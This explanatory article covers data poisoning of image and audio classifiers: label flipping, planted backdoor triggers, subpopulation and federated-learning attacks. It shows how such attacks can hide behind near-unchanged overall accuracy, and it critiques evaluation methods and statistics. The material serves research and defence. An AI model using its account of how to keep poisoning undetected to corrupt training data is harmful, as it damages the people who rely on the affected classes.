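# Damage to single classes and subgroups that overall accuracy hides after data poisoning

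## What average accuracy leaves out

In a data poisoning attack, someone changes or adds training examples so that the trained machine-learning model misbehaves in a way they want. Papers on such attacks usually report the share of ordinary inputs that the poisoned model still classifies correctly, and this figure has often hardly changed. But it is an average over the whole test set, so the model can do much worse on one class of inputs or one group of people while the average barely changes.

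### Poisoned labels and planted triggers

A classifier learns from a training set of labeled examples. Its developers then measure it on a test set of examples it did not learn from. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, reserve the word "test" for data that play no part in development; a validation set, which developers use to tune settings or choose between models, is still development data. Clean accuracy is the share of untampered test inputs that the model classifies correctly.

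Suppose a road-sign classifier has ten classes and a test set with 100 photographs of each, and an attacker wants it to classify stop signs as speed-limit signs. The numbers are invented, but the scenario comes from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), an early and much-copied attack. "Stop" is the source class, the true class of the inputs the attacker wants misclassified, and "speed limit" is the target class, the one the attacker wants them assigned to.

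The crudest method is label flipping. For example, an attacker relabels some training photographs of stop signs as speed-limit signs without changing the images. The model learns from the false labels and begins to misclassify ordinary stop signs.

In a backdoor attack, the attacker puts a trigger, such as a small sticker, on some of the training photographs and labels those as speed-limit signs. The model learns to connect the sticker with that label, so it still recognizes a stop sign unless the sticker is on it, in which case it classifies the sign as a speed limit. Gu and colleagues did this with a yellow Post-it note, among other triggers, and their model lost less than 1% of accuracy on clean images.

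Both methods as described are dirty-label poisoning, because the poisoned examples carry wrong labels. In clean-label poisoning, every label looks correct and the attacker alters only the inputs, for instance by adding the trigger to genuine speed-limit signs. The US standards institute NIST (2025) notes that clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned examples but assume a more realistic attacker, who often cannot control the labels. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) also separates dirty-label from clean-label attacks, and further classifies attacks by whether the trigger works only on inputs from a chosen source class or on inputs from any class.

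Researchers evaluate a backdoor by clean accuracy and attack success rate, which is the share of attacked inputs that get the output the attacker wanted. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) calculates the success rate over triggered inputs from every class except the target class, while *Backdoor Learning* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) defines it over attacked inputs without that exclusion. If triggered speed-limit signs count, a model that ignored the sticker would still score about 10% on the ten-class test, because those signs already belong to the target class.

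### Reading errors off a confusion matrix

A confusion matrix is a table of counts with a row for each true class and a column for each class the model can predict. Correct predictions lie on the diagonal. The matrix below shows the road-sign test before and after label flipping. The eight uninvolved classes are merged, and an arrow marks each count that changes.

| True class | Read as stop | Read as speed limit | Read as one of the other eight |
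|---|---|---|---|
| Stop (100) | 95 → 75 | 2 → 22 | 3 |
| Speed limit (100) | 2 | 95 | 3 |
| Other eight (800) | 3 | 3 | 794, of which 760 correct |

Recall, computed along a row of the confusion matrix, is the share of inputs in a class that the model assigns to that class. Precision, computed down a column, is the share of inputs assigned to a class that truly belong to it. Accuracy is the share of all 1,000 inputs that the model classifies correctly. When the model's answer changes from right to wrong on one stop sign in five, recall for stop signs falls from 95% to 75%, but accuracy falls only from 95% to 93%.

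### Share times recall

The two points follow from an identity on which most of the later cases depend. Let a test set hold N inputs, with nₖ of them in class k, and let the model get cₖ of those right. Accuracy is the sum of all the cₖ divided by N. Multiply and divide each term by nₖ:

accuracy = Σ cₖ / N = Σ (nₖ / N) × (cₖ / nₖ) = Σ pₖ × Rₖ

Here pₖ is the share of the test set that belongs to class k, and Rₖ is the recall on that class. *Visualization of Tradeoff in Evaluation* (Powers, 2015) describes accuracy as an average of the recalls, weighted by how common each class is. In a three-class example from Baygin and colleagues, the classes make up 50%, 30% and 20% of the test set and have recalls of 90%, 83.3% and 50%. The products are 45%, 25% and 10%, which add up to an accuracy of 80%, even though the model misses half of its smallest class.

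If two models face the same test set, the shares do not change between them, and so

change in accuracy = Σ pₖ × (change in Rₖ).

If recall on one class falls by 20 points and recall on the others stays the same, overall accuracy falls by 2 points when there are 10 equally sized classes. The same harm to the class lowers accuracy by only 0.2 points with 100 classes and 0.02 points with 1,000.

Gains in other classes can hide even this small drop in overall accuracy. In the ten-class test, a gain of about 2.2 points in each of the other nine classes would cancel the loss on stop signs. When classes differ in size, a smaller gain can be enough. If a class holding 1% of the test set loses 20 points of recall, a class holding 40% needs to gain only half a point for overall accuracy to return to where it started.

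In *BadNets*, Gu and colleagues discuss an earlier attack in which poisoning 10% of the training data made a model misclassify one class 99% of the time. They judge that a validation set would probably expose the attack. They are right if there are ten equal classes, because misclassifying nearly all of one class lowers overall accuracy by nearly ten points. With 1,000 equal classes, the drop is about a tenth of a point, and only someone who checked that class separately would notice.

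Overall accuracy also depends on the class frequencies of the particular dataset, as *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) stresses. If stop signs make up 1% of a test set but 20% of the signs on some route, a 20-point fall in their recall lowers overall accuracy by 0.2 points in the test and 4 points on that route.

A common remedy is to report macro recall, the plain average of the class recalls, which gives rare and common classes equal weight. In the three-class example, macro recall is 74.4%, while accuracy is 80%. Macro recall helps when classes differ in size. When classes are the same size, it equals accuracy, and a 20-point fall in one class out of 1,000 lowers both by only 0.02 points. Baygin and colleagues conclude that results for each class are needed to find the errors.

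Average accuracy can hide damage to single classes even when there is no attacker. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, studied image models trained on random crops of photographs, a routine technique that raises average accuracy on ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes. Earlier work had found that strong cropping lowered accuracy on some classes by up to 20 points. In their study, the 50 worst-hit classes lost about 5 points on average by the original labels. Those classes are 5% of the total, so their loss lowers overall accuracy by a quarter of a point, and a gain of under 0.3 points across the other 950 is enough to offset it.

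Much of the apparent damage came from the labels, however. Many ImageNet photographs fit more than one label, and when Kirichenko and colleagues accepted any plausible answer, the same 50 classes lost only about 1 point. Accuracy on "barn spider" dropped from 63% to 47% with the original labels, but when any plausible label counted, it was highest with the strongest cropping. Some classes still lost accuracy, though none lost more than 11 points. Checking the images can help show whether a drop in one class's recall is real harm or a result of the labels.

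### What recall misses in the target class

In the road-sign example, the model recognised 95 of the 100 speed-limit signs both before and after the attack, so recall alone shows no change in the target class.

The attack does change the "speed limit" column of the matrix. Before the attack, the model predicted "speed limit" 100 times and was right 95 times, a precision of 95%. Afterwards it predicts "speed limit" 120 times and is still right 95 times, so precision drops to 79% and about one in five of these predictions is wrong. Precision for stop signs barely changes (75 right out of 80, or 94%), because the stop signs that the model now misclassifies no longer count in that column. Label flipping between two classes thus lowers the recall of the source class and the precision of the target class, and a table that lists only one of the two measures omits one of these effects.

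Powers also states that accuracy is the average of the class precisions, weighted by how often the model predicts each class, so the average can hide low precision on one class just as it can hide low recall.

Kirichenko and colleagues found the same kind of damage to single classes without any poisoning. Heavy cropping leaves little more than a wheel in some photographs of cars, so the model learns to label wheels as "car", and recall on "wheel" falls. Earlier researchers had tried changing the cropping for the classes that lost recall, but it did not work. Kirichenko and colleagues instead changed the cropping for classes with a growing number of false positives, such as "car", and accuracy on the affected group rose by 2.5%.

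### Subgroups inside a class

A class is the set of examples that share a label. A subgroup is a part of the data defined by something other than the label alone, such as a patient's age, the background of a photograph or membership in a cluster of similar inputs. Recall on a class is the average of the recall on its subgroups, weighted by each subgroup's share of the class. A per-class table can therefore hide low recall on a subgroup, just as overall accuracy can hide low recall on a class.

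*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) gives medical examples. A model for detecting hip fractures on X-rays had an overall recall of 98.1%, but its recall was 90.0% on subtle fractures, which were 6% of the cases. Excluding the subtle fractures raises recall by only about half a point.

Their chest X-ray result is worse. The model had an AUC of 0.87 for collapsed lungs, meaning it had an 87% chance of ranking a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. In 80% of the positive cases, the X-ray showed a chest drain, the tube doctors use to treat the condition. The AUC was 0.94 for those cases but 0.77 for patients without a drain, who are untreated and for whom a collapsed lung can be fatal. The label "collapsed lung" covered both groups, so per-class figures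 could not separate them. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) still describes this as a current problem, and adds that the subsets on which medical models fail do not always match the patient data developers have.

When subgroups are known in advance, researchers often report worst-group accuracy, the model's lowest accuracy on any of them. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, formed groups by combining the label with one other attribute. On CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, the task was to tell blond hair from dark, and the attribute was gender. A standard model reached 94.8% accuracy on average and 41.1% on its worst group. Blond men, the smallest group, made up 0.9% of the training images, and a group that small with 41.1% accuracy lowers the average by only about half a percentage point. Training that targeted the worst group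 and stopped early raised worst-group accuracy to 88.3%, while average accuracy fell to 91.8%, so the data did not make the low figure unavoidable.

On Waterbirds, where the label is the type of bird and the attribute is the background, the standard model had an average accuracy of 97.3% and a worst-group accuracy of 60.0%. The worst-group figure needs some caution because *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) notes a known error in the dataset, which labels three landbird species as waterbirds.

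Worst-group accuracy can also miss poisoning. It reports only the lowest accuracy of any group, so if one group is already at 60%, an attack can lower another from 90% to 65% without changing the reported number. The number also doesn't identify the worst group. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026), which studies a related minimum over groups, found that when all groups shared one decision threshold, the same group came last in 85–100% of a standard model's evaluations (on CelebA, blond men again). When each group had its own threshold, no group came last in more than 41% of evaluations.

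### Harm as the aim and harm as a side effect

Because overall accuracy is an average, it can hide damage to a single class or subgroup. Whether poisoning causes such hidden damage has to be tested empirically, and that means answering two questions that require different evidence.

One question is whether an attack aimed at a group can stay hidden in the average. In *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020) distinguish the inputs on which an attacker wants the model to fail from those on which it should keep working. In a subpopulation attack, the model is meant to fail on ordinary members of the group, with no trigger added, and to perform as before on everyone else. A small group suits the attacker because it counts for little in the average. NIST contrasts these attacks with those meant to ruin a model for everyone, which usually show up in standard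 metrics. An experimenter can answer the question by choosing the group beforehand, poisoning the data, and measuring error inside and outside the group.

An ordinary backdoor might also harm some classes on clean inputs, although nobody intended it. In the scheme of Jagielski and colleagues, a backdoor should cause failures only on triggered inputs and leave all natural data unaffected. But the attacker has an incentive to protect clean inputs only to the extent that the victim checks them. In *BadNets*, the user accepts any model whose overall validation accuracy reaches a set threshold. Guo and colleagues similarly require a model with a stealthy backdoor to have roughly the same clean accuracy as an honest model. Neither condition sets a requirement for individual classes.

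*Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) planted backdoors in several kinds of classifier for handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), both of which have ten classes. The attacks succeeded at least 96.67% of the time. Clean accuracy changed by at most 1.15 points on the digits, and the largest loss on clothing was 3.3 points. With ten equal classes, that 3.3-point loss could reflect a 3.3-point drop in recall for every class or a 33-point drop for just one. The drop in one class could be even larger if other classes improved. Overall clean accuracy can't distinguish between these cases.

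Evidence of side effects has to come from comparing the class-by-class results of a clean model and a backdoored one. This evidence is easier to misread than evidence about attacks aimed at a particular class or subgroup. With side effects, no target is known in advance, so researchers have to check every class, and the worst of many classes will look somewhat damaged through sampling error alone.

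## Telling damage to a small class from noise

In *Poisoned Acoustics*, Dahme (2025) relabelled recordings of trucks as cars in the training data of a classifier that identifies vehicles by sound. Dahme reports that the classifier then called nearly every truck a car, while its overall accuracy did not change. This claim is simple enough to check by hand. The evidence is a single-author preprint, and Dahme is a partner at the investment firm Hack VC.

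### Forty-eight relabelled trucks

The recordings are about 9,600 clips from road junctions in Melbourne, each of a single vehicle. Cars make up 84.4% of the clips, trams 6.3% and trucks 2.7%, and the rest are buses, motorcycles and bicycles. Dahme converted each clip into a spectrogram, an image of the frequencies present at each moment, and trained a small neural network to sort the images into the six classes.

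The attack is plain label flipping, with trucks as the source class and cars as the target class. The attack success rate is the share of ordinary test trucks that the model classifies as cars. Dahme trained three models at each poisoning level, each from a different random seed, which determines the network's starting weights and other random choices in training.

| Labels flipped | As a share of about 182 training trucks | Overall accuracy | Test trucks called cars (95% interval) |
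|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 87.6% | ≈0% |
| 48 | 26% | 87.6% | 95.7% (88.4–100%) |
| 96 | 53% | 87.4% | 94.9% (83.8–100%) |
| 192 | 105% | 86.4% | 95.7% (92.0–99.4%) |

The second column is calculated from Dahme's count of training trucks. Its last entry is impossible because a class of 182 doesn't have 192 labels to flip. Either the count is wrong, some flips fell outside the training set, or the attack flipped every truck label. In that last case, the training data for that row contained no examples labelled "truck".

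Dahme explains the steady accuracy with a bound that follows from the share-times-recall identity. If a model fails on a whole class, overall accuracy falls by at most that class's share of the data, which is 2.7 points for trucks. The bound is useful and correct apart from two points. It depends on the class's share of the test set, not of the training data as Dahme states. If the test set held equal numbers of all six vehicles, losing the trucks could lower accuracy by 16.7 points. The bound also covers only damage inside the class, so Dahme is wrong that it holds for every attack method. Poison that harms other classes as well can lower accuracy further.

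### Did the clean model recognise trucks?

If the model recognised every truck before poisoning, calling 95.7% of them cars should have lowered accuracy by about 2.6 points, to 85.0%. Dahme reports 87.6% both before and after. According to the preprint, a loss of this size is smaller than the variation between training runs, but Dahme reports no measurement of that variation, which would have had to cancel the loss almost exactly.

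A likelier explanation is that the clean model recognised few trucks in the first place. A program that labelled every vehicle "car" would score 84.4%, only 3.2 points less than the clean model. If the clean model got every car right, it recognised only about a fifth of the other vehicles. It could have reached that fifth by recognising half of the trams, even if it recognised no trucks.

A gain among the cars may also have offset the loss. A model that stops predicting "truck" also stops misclassifying cars as trucks. If the clean model misclassified about 3% of cars this way, correcting those errors would make up for every lost truck.

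Dahme's entry of "≈0%" for the clean model suggests that it did not call trucks cars. But the entry has no interval, and the model could have called trucks buses or trams, which would lower truck recall just as much. A rate near zero would also be surprising. Abeßer, Gourishetti and colleagues (2021), in *IDMT-Traffic*, trained several unpoisoned networks on recordings of German roads. One of them called 60.2% of trucks cars and recognised only 38.8%, although its overall accuracy works out at about 94.5%. Their test was harder in one way, since the test road had a higher speed limit than the roads in the training data. Still, if someone had poisoned that network and measured only the result, they would have blamed the attack for errors that the network was already making.

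Another reason for doubt is that the effect in the table does not grow with the dose. Flipping 26% of the truck labels did as much damage as flipping all of them. At the lowest dose, roughly three in four training clips of trucks were still labelled "truck", so "truck" should have remained the best answer for any sound that the network could clearly tell apart from a car. In an idealised two-class case, this dose changes the answer only for trucks to which the clean model gave a probability between 50% and 68% of being a truck. Real networks trained on 182 examples follow this rule less closely, but a flat response would also be expected if the network had trouble telling most trucks from cars even without flipped labels.

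The preprint therefore supports the claims that the poisoned models classified nearly all test trucks as cars and that overall accuracy is a poor way to detect damage to a class this small. It does not establish how much of the failure the poison caused, because Dahme does not report the clean model's recall on trucks. The preprint recommends per-class scores and confusion matrices for detecting label flipping, but Dahme provides neither for the models in the experiment.

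### The trigger that made no difference

In a second experiment, Dahme stamped a 12-by-12-pixel white square in the corner of the 48 relabelled spectrograms. This should have created a backdoor that made the model classify trucks as cars when the square was present. Instead, the model classified 94.87% of test trucks as cars both with and without the square. Overall accuracy was 87.44%.

Dahme names this "trigger-dominance collapse". The 48 poisoned clips are about 26% of the training trucks, and Dahme argues that the remaining clean ones were too few for the model to learn what a truck sounds like. It then failed on every kind of truck, and the trigger had nothing left to do. In that case the backdoor is label flipping with an unnecessary decoration. (It would also be easy to catch. The preprint lists confusion matrices as unable to detect a backdoor, but this one would have stood out in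 the truck row.)

The explanation is plausible, but the experiment could hardly have detected a working trigger. 94.87% is 37 out of 39, and 39 is 15% of the roughly 260 trucks in the dataset, a common size for a test split. That left only two test trucks whose label the square could change to car. The result would look the same if the clean model already called most trucks cars. A better test would be to stamp the square on buses and trams and check whether the model calls them cars too, which would show that it had learned the trigger.

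### Rare classes in a larger study

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RPP*, studied backdoors in imbalanced data using more datasets and more kinds of attack. In their main set-up, they shrank nine of ten classes, added a trigger to some images from these rare classes and relabelled those images as the common class. They defined the imbalance ratio as the size of the largest class divided by the size of the smallest. They did not change the test sets.

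Attacks became easier as the imbalance grew. In a test on handwritten digits, with a trigger of moderate strength and 0.3% of the training data poisoned, the model assigned 39.2% of triggered images to the common class when the classes were equal in size. That share rose to 49.4% at an imbalance ratio of 10 and to 100% at a ratio of 100.

Part of this comes from researchers counting poison as a share of the whole training set. At a ratio of 200, each rare digit has about 30 training images and the common one about 6,000. A poison rate of 0.3% is 18 images, which is nearly 7% of the rare images. In the balanced set, the same rate is 180 images but only about 0.33% of the images in those nine classes. Similarly, Dahme's rate of 0.5% amounted to a quarter of the trucks.

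The trigger mattered here, however. At a ratio of 200, the weakest trigger sent 36.0% of images to the common class and a stronger one sent 99.5%. If the model had just been assigning rare digits to the common class, the trigger's strength would have made little difference. Lin and colleagues also tried a training method that corrects for class frequency, this time on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. At a ratio of 200, the success rate fell only from 99.7% to 94.3%. So class imbalance alone does not turn a backdoor into label flipping, contrary to Dahme's general conclusion. This more likely happens when the attacker poisons a large part of one class, or when the class was already hard to recognise.

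Like the preprint, the study by Lin and colleagues has no unpoisoned model for comparison on clean inputs from the rare classes. Among its poisoned models, the AUC for the rare classes in CIFAR-10 falls from 0.996 with classes of equal size to 0.786 at an imbalance ratio of 200. At that ratio a rare class has only 25 training photographs, which could explain the whole fall. An unpoisoned model trained with the same class sizes would show how much the backdoor added.

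They also found that class imbalance can defeat detectors, which search training data for poisoned examples. Activation clustering, an older method that groups examples by a network's internal responses, caught 97.8% of poisoned CIFAR-10 images when classes were equal in size and none at an imbalance ratio of 200. Many detectors compare each example with the statistics of its class, and 25 examples are too few to estimate those statistics well.

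Lin and colleagues propose a detector, also called RPP, that judges each image separately. It adds random noise to an image and measures how much the model's predicted probabilities change. A strong trigger keeps these probabilities stable, so the detector flags images whose probabilities barely change. It sets the threshold using a small set of images known to be clean. With equally sized classes, RPP caught 98.5% of poisoned images and wrongly flagged 5.9% of clean ones. At an imbalance ratio of 200, it caught 83.3% of poisoned images and wrongly flagged 14.3% of clean ones.

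One of the method's mathematical guarantees caps these false alarms at about 6% with the settings used. It assumes that the inspected images and the known clean ones come from the same distribution. But the model has trained on the inspected images and not on the known clean ones, which may be why the measured rate is higher.

### How large a drop has to be

Even with a clean model to compare against, a small class gives an imprecise answer. If a model has recall R on a class and the test set holds n independent examples of it, the standard error of the measured recall is

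√(R × (1 − R) / n).

The standard error of a class's recall is the typical distance between the measured recall and the value that unlimited test examples would give. At 90% recall, it is 0.95 percentage points with 1,000 images of the class and 4.2 points with 50. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors each way, so a measured recall of 90% on 50 images is compatible with a true recall anywhere from the low 80s to the high 90s.

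The formula fails near 0% and 100%. A model that classifies 39 out of 39 trucks correctly would have a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that it would never misclassify a truck. Wilson's interval, a standard alternative, avoids this and runs from about 83% to 99% for 37 out of 39.

Examples must also be independent. *IDMT-Traffic* and similar collections contain many clips from the same few roads, and a test set might include the same truck several times. The usual correction is to use clustered standard errors, which *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes for language model tests with several questions about the same passage. When answers within a cluster always agree, each cluster counts as a single observation. Fifty clips of ten trucks would then give a standard error of 9.5 points at 90% recall, more than twice the figure for fifty separate trucks.

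Testing two models on the same inputs makes the comparison more precise, because the researcher can ignore every input on which they agree. If a clean model recognises 45 of 50 trucks and a poisoned one recognises 39, recall drops by 12 points. Had the models been tested on different sets of 50 trucks, the standard error of that difference would be about 7 points, and the drop could easily be chance. When both are tested on the same 50 trucks, the researcher can use McNemar's test, which needs only the number of trucks the poisoned model lost and the number it gained. If it lost six and gained none, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 3% of the time. If it lost ten and gained four, the probability is about 18%. These counts can't be worked out from published recall figures, so researchers have to report them or release the individual predictions.

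### Seeds and baselines

A paired test compares two models on the same inputs, which removes much of the random variation from the choice of inputs but none of the variation from training. Two networks trained on identical data from different seeds will disagree on some inputs, and they may disagree often on a rare class. A single clean model and a single poisoned model can therefore differ significantly on a paired test even if the poison had no effect.

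The remedy is to train several models of each kind and compare the difference between the two averages with the spread within each set. Three seeds are few for this, because a 95% interval around their average extends about 2.5 standard deviations each way, compared with about 0.7 for ten seeds.

Running more seeds cannot make up for a small test set, either. All three of Dahme's intervals match what three runs on 39 test trucks would give. At the lowest dose, for instance, if the three runs classified 38, 38 and 36 of the trucks as cars, the mean would be 95.7% and the interval would start at 88.4%. Such an interval describes how much the result varies between runs on those 39 trucks. It leaves out the uncertainty about how other trucks would be classified, which would remain even after a thousand runs.

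The baseline should be a model retrained from the same starting point, with the same settings and the same data without the poison. A model downloaded from elsewhere is not a suitable baseline, because it may differ in architecture, training time or class balance, and any of these can change recall on a rare class.

For label flipping, a second baseline is worth training. Relabelling 48 truck clips removes 48 correct examples and adds 48 false ones. Comparing the poisoned model with one trained with those clips deleted separates the damage caused by having fewer trucks from the damage caused by the false labels.

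### One class or a hundred

Dahme chose trucks in advance, so a single test of truck recall would have been enough. Anyone searching for side effects has to test every class. With 100 classes and the usual 5% threshold, about five will show a significant change even when nothing has changed, and roughly half of those will look like losses. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is over 99%.

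The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. This limits false alarms but makes real damage easier to miss. In an unpaired comparison of two models on 100 classes, with 100 test images per class and recall around 90%, a class chosen in advance has to lose about 8 points to pass the ordinary threshold. A class found by searching through all 100 has to lose about 15 points to pass the corrected one. A backdoor could therefore take 10 points from one class without the drop being significant after correction, so finding no significant damage is weak evidence that there was none.

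Reporting only the worst results also creates a bias. In the same example, if no class had truly changed, the class with the largest measured loss would still appear to lose 10 to 11 points on average. Papers on subpopulation attacks that report the damage for the worst one, five or ten groups are open to this bias, especially if the groups are small.

In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, a paper on fairness between groups of people, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) show that common summaries of group differences, such as the gap between the best-served and worst-served group, exaggerate the true differences on average. The expected value of the measured variance between groups is the true variance plus the average squared standard error. If a model had exactly 90% recall on every one of many groups, each with 50 test examples, the measured recalls would still have a standard deviation of about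 4 points.

The bootstrap, a common way of estimating intervals by resampling the test data, does not solve this. Resampling adds its own noise to the groups, so the intervals tend to be too high and can miss the true value far more often than they should. Lum and colleagues subtract both sources of noise from the variance. When they applied this correction to census data on income, differences between groups that had looked statistically significant no longer were.

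Splitting the test set is a cruder remedy that also works for the worst class. The researcher uses one half to find the classes that seem most damaged and the other half to measure the damage. Chance errors in the first half do not carry over, so the second measurement is free of the selection bias, though it uses fewer images. The second measurement should also use models trained with new random seeds, since a class may have come last because of one unlucky training run.

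### When there is no clean model

Retraining is often impossible because the training data may be private or an outsider may have only the poisoned model. Other sources can still supply some of the information that retraining would have provided.

The easiest check is the one applied to the trucks above. The class shares and the overall accuracy limit what the clean model can have achieved, but these limits are often wide. For the trucks, they allow any clean recall from zero to 100%. Comparing the clean model with a program that always gives the most common answer shows how much of the model's accuracy required skill.

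An unpoisoned class of similar size and difficulty can stand in for the missing baseline. Buses and trucks each make up 2.7% of the Melbourne clips, and Dahme did not change the bus labels. If the poisoned model recognised most buses but almost no trucks, the natural explanation would be poisoning, whereas if it recognised few of either, the natural explanation would be the small number of clips. The comparison is imperfect because buses may be easier to hear, but it requires only the poisoned model's confusion matrix.

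Someone who has the training data but doesn't know which labels are false can retrain on a subset that a trusted person has checked. Listening to every clip in a class of 182 takes an afternoon. Researchers who control the poisoning themselves can also test smaller amounts. Training models with 5, 10 and 20 flipped truck labels would have shown whether Dahme's failure rate climbs from near zero or starts high.

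Comparing triggered with untriggered inputs on the same poisoned model isolates the effect of the trigger. It can't show how the poisoning affected performance on clean inputs, because both measurements include any such effect.

The cause of the damage may not matter when deciding whether to deploy a model. A model that misclassifies 37 of 39 trucks as cars is unfit to enforce a weight limit, whether the errors come from an attack or from having too few trucks in the training data. Someone repairing the model does need to know the cause, because collecting more trucks will not help much if the same attacker can change their labels.

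## Label flipping in federated learning

In federated learning, many participants train one model together without sharing their data. In each round, a server sends the current model to some of the participants. Each trains it on its own data and returns the new parameters, which the server averages to produce the model for the next round. Because the server has no access to the training data, it cannot check the labels, and anyone who controls a participant can flip that participant's labels without changing the software.

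Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*, were early to measure how label flipping affects each class. They split the training images of CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST evenly and at random among 50 participants. In each of 200 rounds, the server chose five participants, who each made one pass through their images. The malicious participants, between 2% and 50% of the total, relabelled all their images of one class (the source) as another (the target) and otherwise trained as instructed. Tolpegin and colleagues tested three pairs of classes on each dataset and by default ran each experiment ten times.

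Because the split was even, roughly 10% of the source-class labels are false when 10% of participants are malicious. The table gives the change in recall at that level, in percentage points. The last column is calculated from the other three, which is possible because the ten classes are equally common in both test sets.

| Source → target | Source recall | Target recall | Other eight classes, summed | Overall accuracy |
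|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane → bird | −6.28 | +1.58 | 0.34 | −0.44 |
| Automobile → truck | −6.22 | +2.28 | 0.16 | −0.38 |
| Dog → cat | −6.12 | +3.00 | 0.17 | −0.30 |
| Trouser → dress | −2.23 | +0.25 | 0.01 | −0.20 |
| Coat → shirt | −9.96 | +2.40 | 0.09 | −0.75 |
| Shirt → T-shirt | −8.87 | +2.59 | 0.20 | −0.61 |

On CIFAR-10 (the first three rows), the source class loses about 6 points, while overall accuracy falls by less than half a point. Tolpegin and colleagues conclude that the attack barely affects the other eight classes. The figures support only the weaker claim that the combined accuracy of those eight barely changes, because gains and losses among them cancel in the sum.

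There is still good reason to expect small changes there. *Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning* (Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2022) analyzes how a flipped label affects the network's last layer, which has one output per class. For each training image, the error at the output matching the image's label is the predicted probability minus 1, and the error at every other output is the predicted probability itself. Training raises outputs with a negative error and lowers those with a positive one.

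A ten-class model might assign a photograph of a dog a 60% probability of being a dog and a 30% probability of being a cat. An honest participant's errors are then −0.4 for "dog" and +0.3 for "cat", while those of a malicious participant who labels the photograph "cat" are +0.6 and −0.7. Their errors at the other eight outputs are identical, so the two participants conflict directly only over dogs and cats. However, all ten classes share the earlier layers, so some of the damage can spread to the other classes.

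### Where the lost recall goes

With 40% of participants relabelling dogs as cats, dog recall fell to 0%. Overall accuracy fell only from 78.3% to 74.4%.

The clean model had recognised 69.2% of the dogs. Losing 69.2 points in one of ten equal classes should lower overall accuracy by 6.9 points, but it fell by 3.9. The other nine classes must have made up the missing 3 points, with about 300 more of their 9,000 test images classified correctly.

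Cat recall probably rose the most. The clean model classified 200 of the 1,000 test dogs as cats, and it probably classified many cats as dogs too, since such confusion is usually mutual. A model that never predicts "dog" cannot make that mistake and would label most of those cats correctly. Tolpegin and colleagues do not report cat recall for this case, but the 3-point gain with 10% malicious participants is consistent with a rise.

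Flipping labels from a source class, such as dogs, to a target class, such as cats, lowers recall on dogs but raises it on cats, and this gain hides part of the harm. The potential loss is larger than the potential gain, because the poisoned model can misclassify every dog image that the clean model got right but can improve only on the cat images that the clean model got wrong.

The target class loses precision, as with the speed-limit signs earlier. If the model now labels the 692 dogs it used to recognise as "cat", in addition to the 200 it already mislabelled that way, it labels 892 dogs as "cat" in total. Even if it also recognised all 1,000 cats, only 53% of its "cat" predictions would be right.

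Damage to one class is easier to see in overall accuracy when the clean model makes few mistakes, at least when there are only ten classes, because the other classes have little room to improve and offset the loss. In *Federated Art Chase*, Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026) trained a model to recognise ten kinds of sketch, with ten participants who all took part in every round. The clean model was 97.6% accurate. When all ten participants relabelled circles as donuts, the model classified 97.8% of test circles as donuts. That should lower overall accuracy by 9.78 points, and the measured drop was 9.70.

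Their experiment also shows that the percentage of malicious participants can be a poor measure of the dose. Perifanis and Pavlidis gave participants uneven mixes of sketches:

| Malicious participants | Share of circles relabelled | Test circles classified as donuts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 2.2% | 0.6% |
| 30% | 64.3% | 12.6% |
| 50% | 21.4% | 0.6% |
| 100% | 100% | 97.8% |

Half of the participants did no damage because they held few circles, but a group of three that held most of the circles did some. Each row is a single run, but the gaps are large.

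The larger dose of poison did less damage in these two experiments. Relabelling 64% of the circles made the model miss about an eighth of them, while relabelling 40% of the dogs made it miss them all. This may be partly because dogs and cats are harder to tell apart than circles and donuts. Perifanis and Pavlidis also started from an accurate model and let participants retrain only its last layer, which limits what an attacker can change, and they stopped after 50 rounds, when the failure rate was still rising. Even so, a recall of exactly zero is surprising when 60% of the dog labels were correct. In the idealised two-class case from the previous section, the poisoned model should still recognise any dog to which the clean model gave a probability above 83%. Tolpegin and colleagues do not explain why theirs recognised none.

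### The last round matters most

In experiments by Tolpegin and colleagues, the damage depended heavily on who took part in the final round. Dog recall averaged 57.5% when at least one of the five participants in that round was malicious, compared with 73.1% when all five were honest. For coats in Fashion-MNIST, the figures were 51.5% and 89.6%.

A federated model can recover from label flipping because each round starts from the current model and averages in updates from honest participants, which move it back towards the correct labels. When malicious participants stopped after round 75, the model usually ended up with about the same recall as an unpoisoned one. When a round had three or four more malicious participants than the one before, source-class recall could drop by 40 to 60 points, and it recovered just as fast when they were gone.

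An average over runs can therefore describe none of them well. With five malicious participants out of 50 and five places per round, the chance that at least one is in the last round is 42%. A loss of 15.6 points in 42% of runs and none in the rest averages 6.6 points, close to the 6.12 reported for dogs. (For the other pairs, the same calculation gives between about half and a little over twice the reported loss.)

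This raises a doubt about the recall table. Tolpegin and colleagues give a standard deviation between runs of at most 1.45 points for the source class, but if runs ended at either 57.5% or 73.1%, it would be nearly 8. The table may average over several rounds instead of using only the last. That could also explain why the paper elsewhere puts the loss for airplanes, again with 10% malicious participants, at 10.2 points instead of 6.28. Every set of figures in the paper shows the same direction of effect, but the exact size at low doses is unclear.

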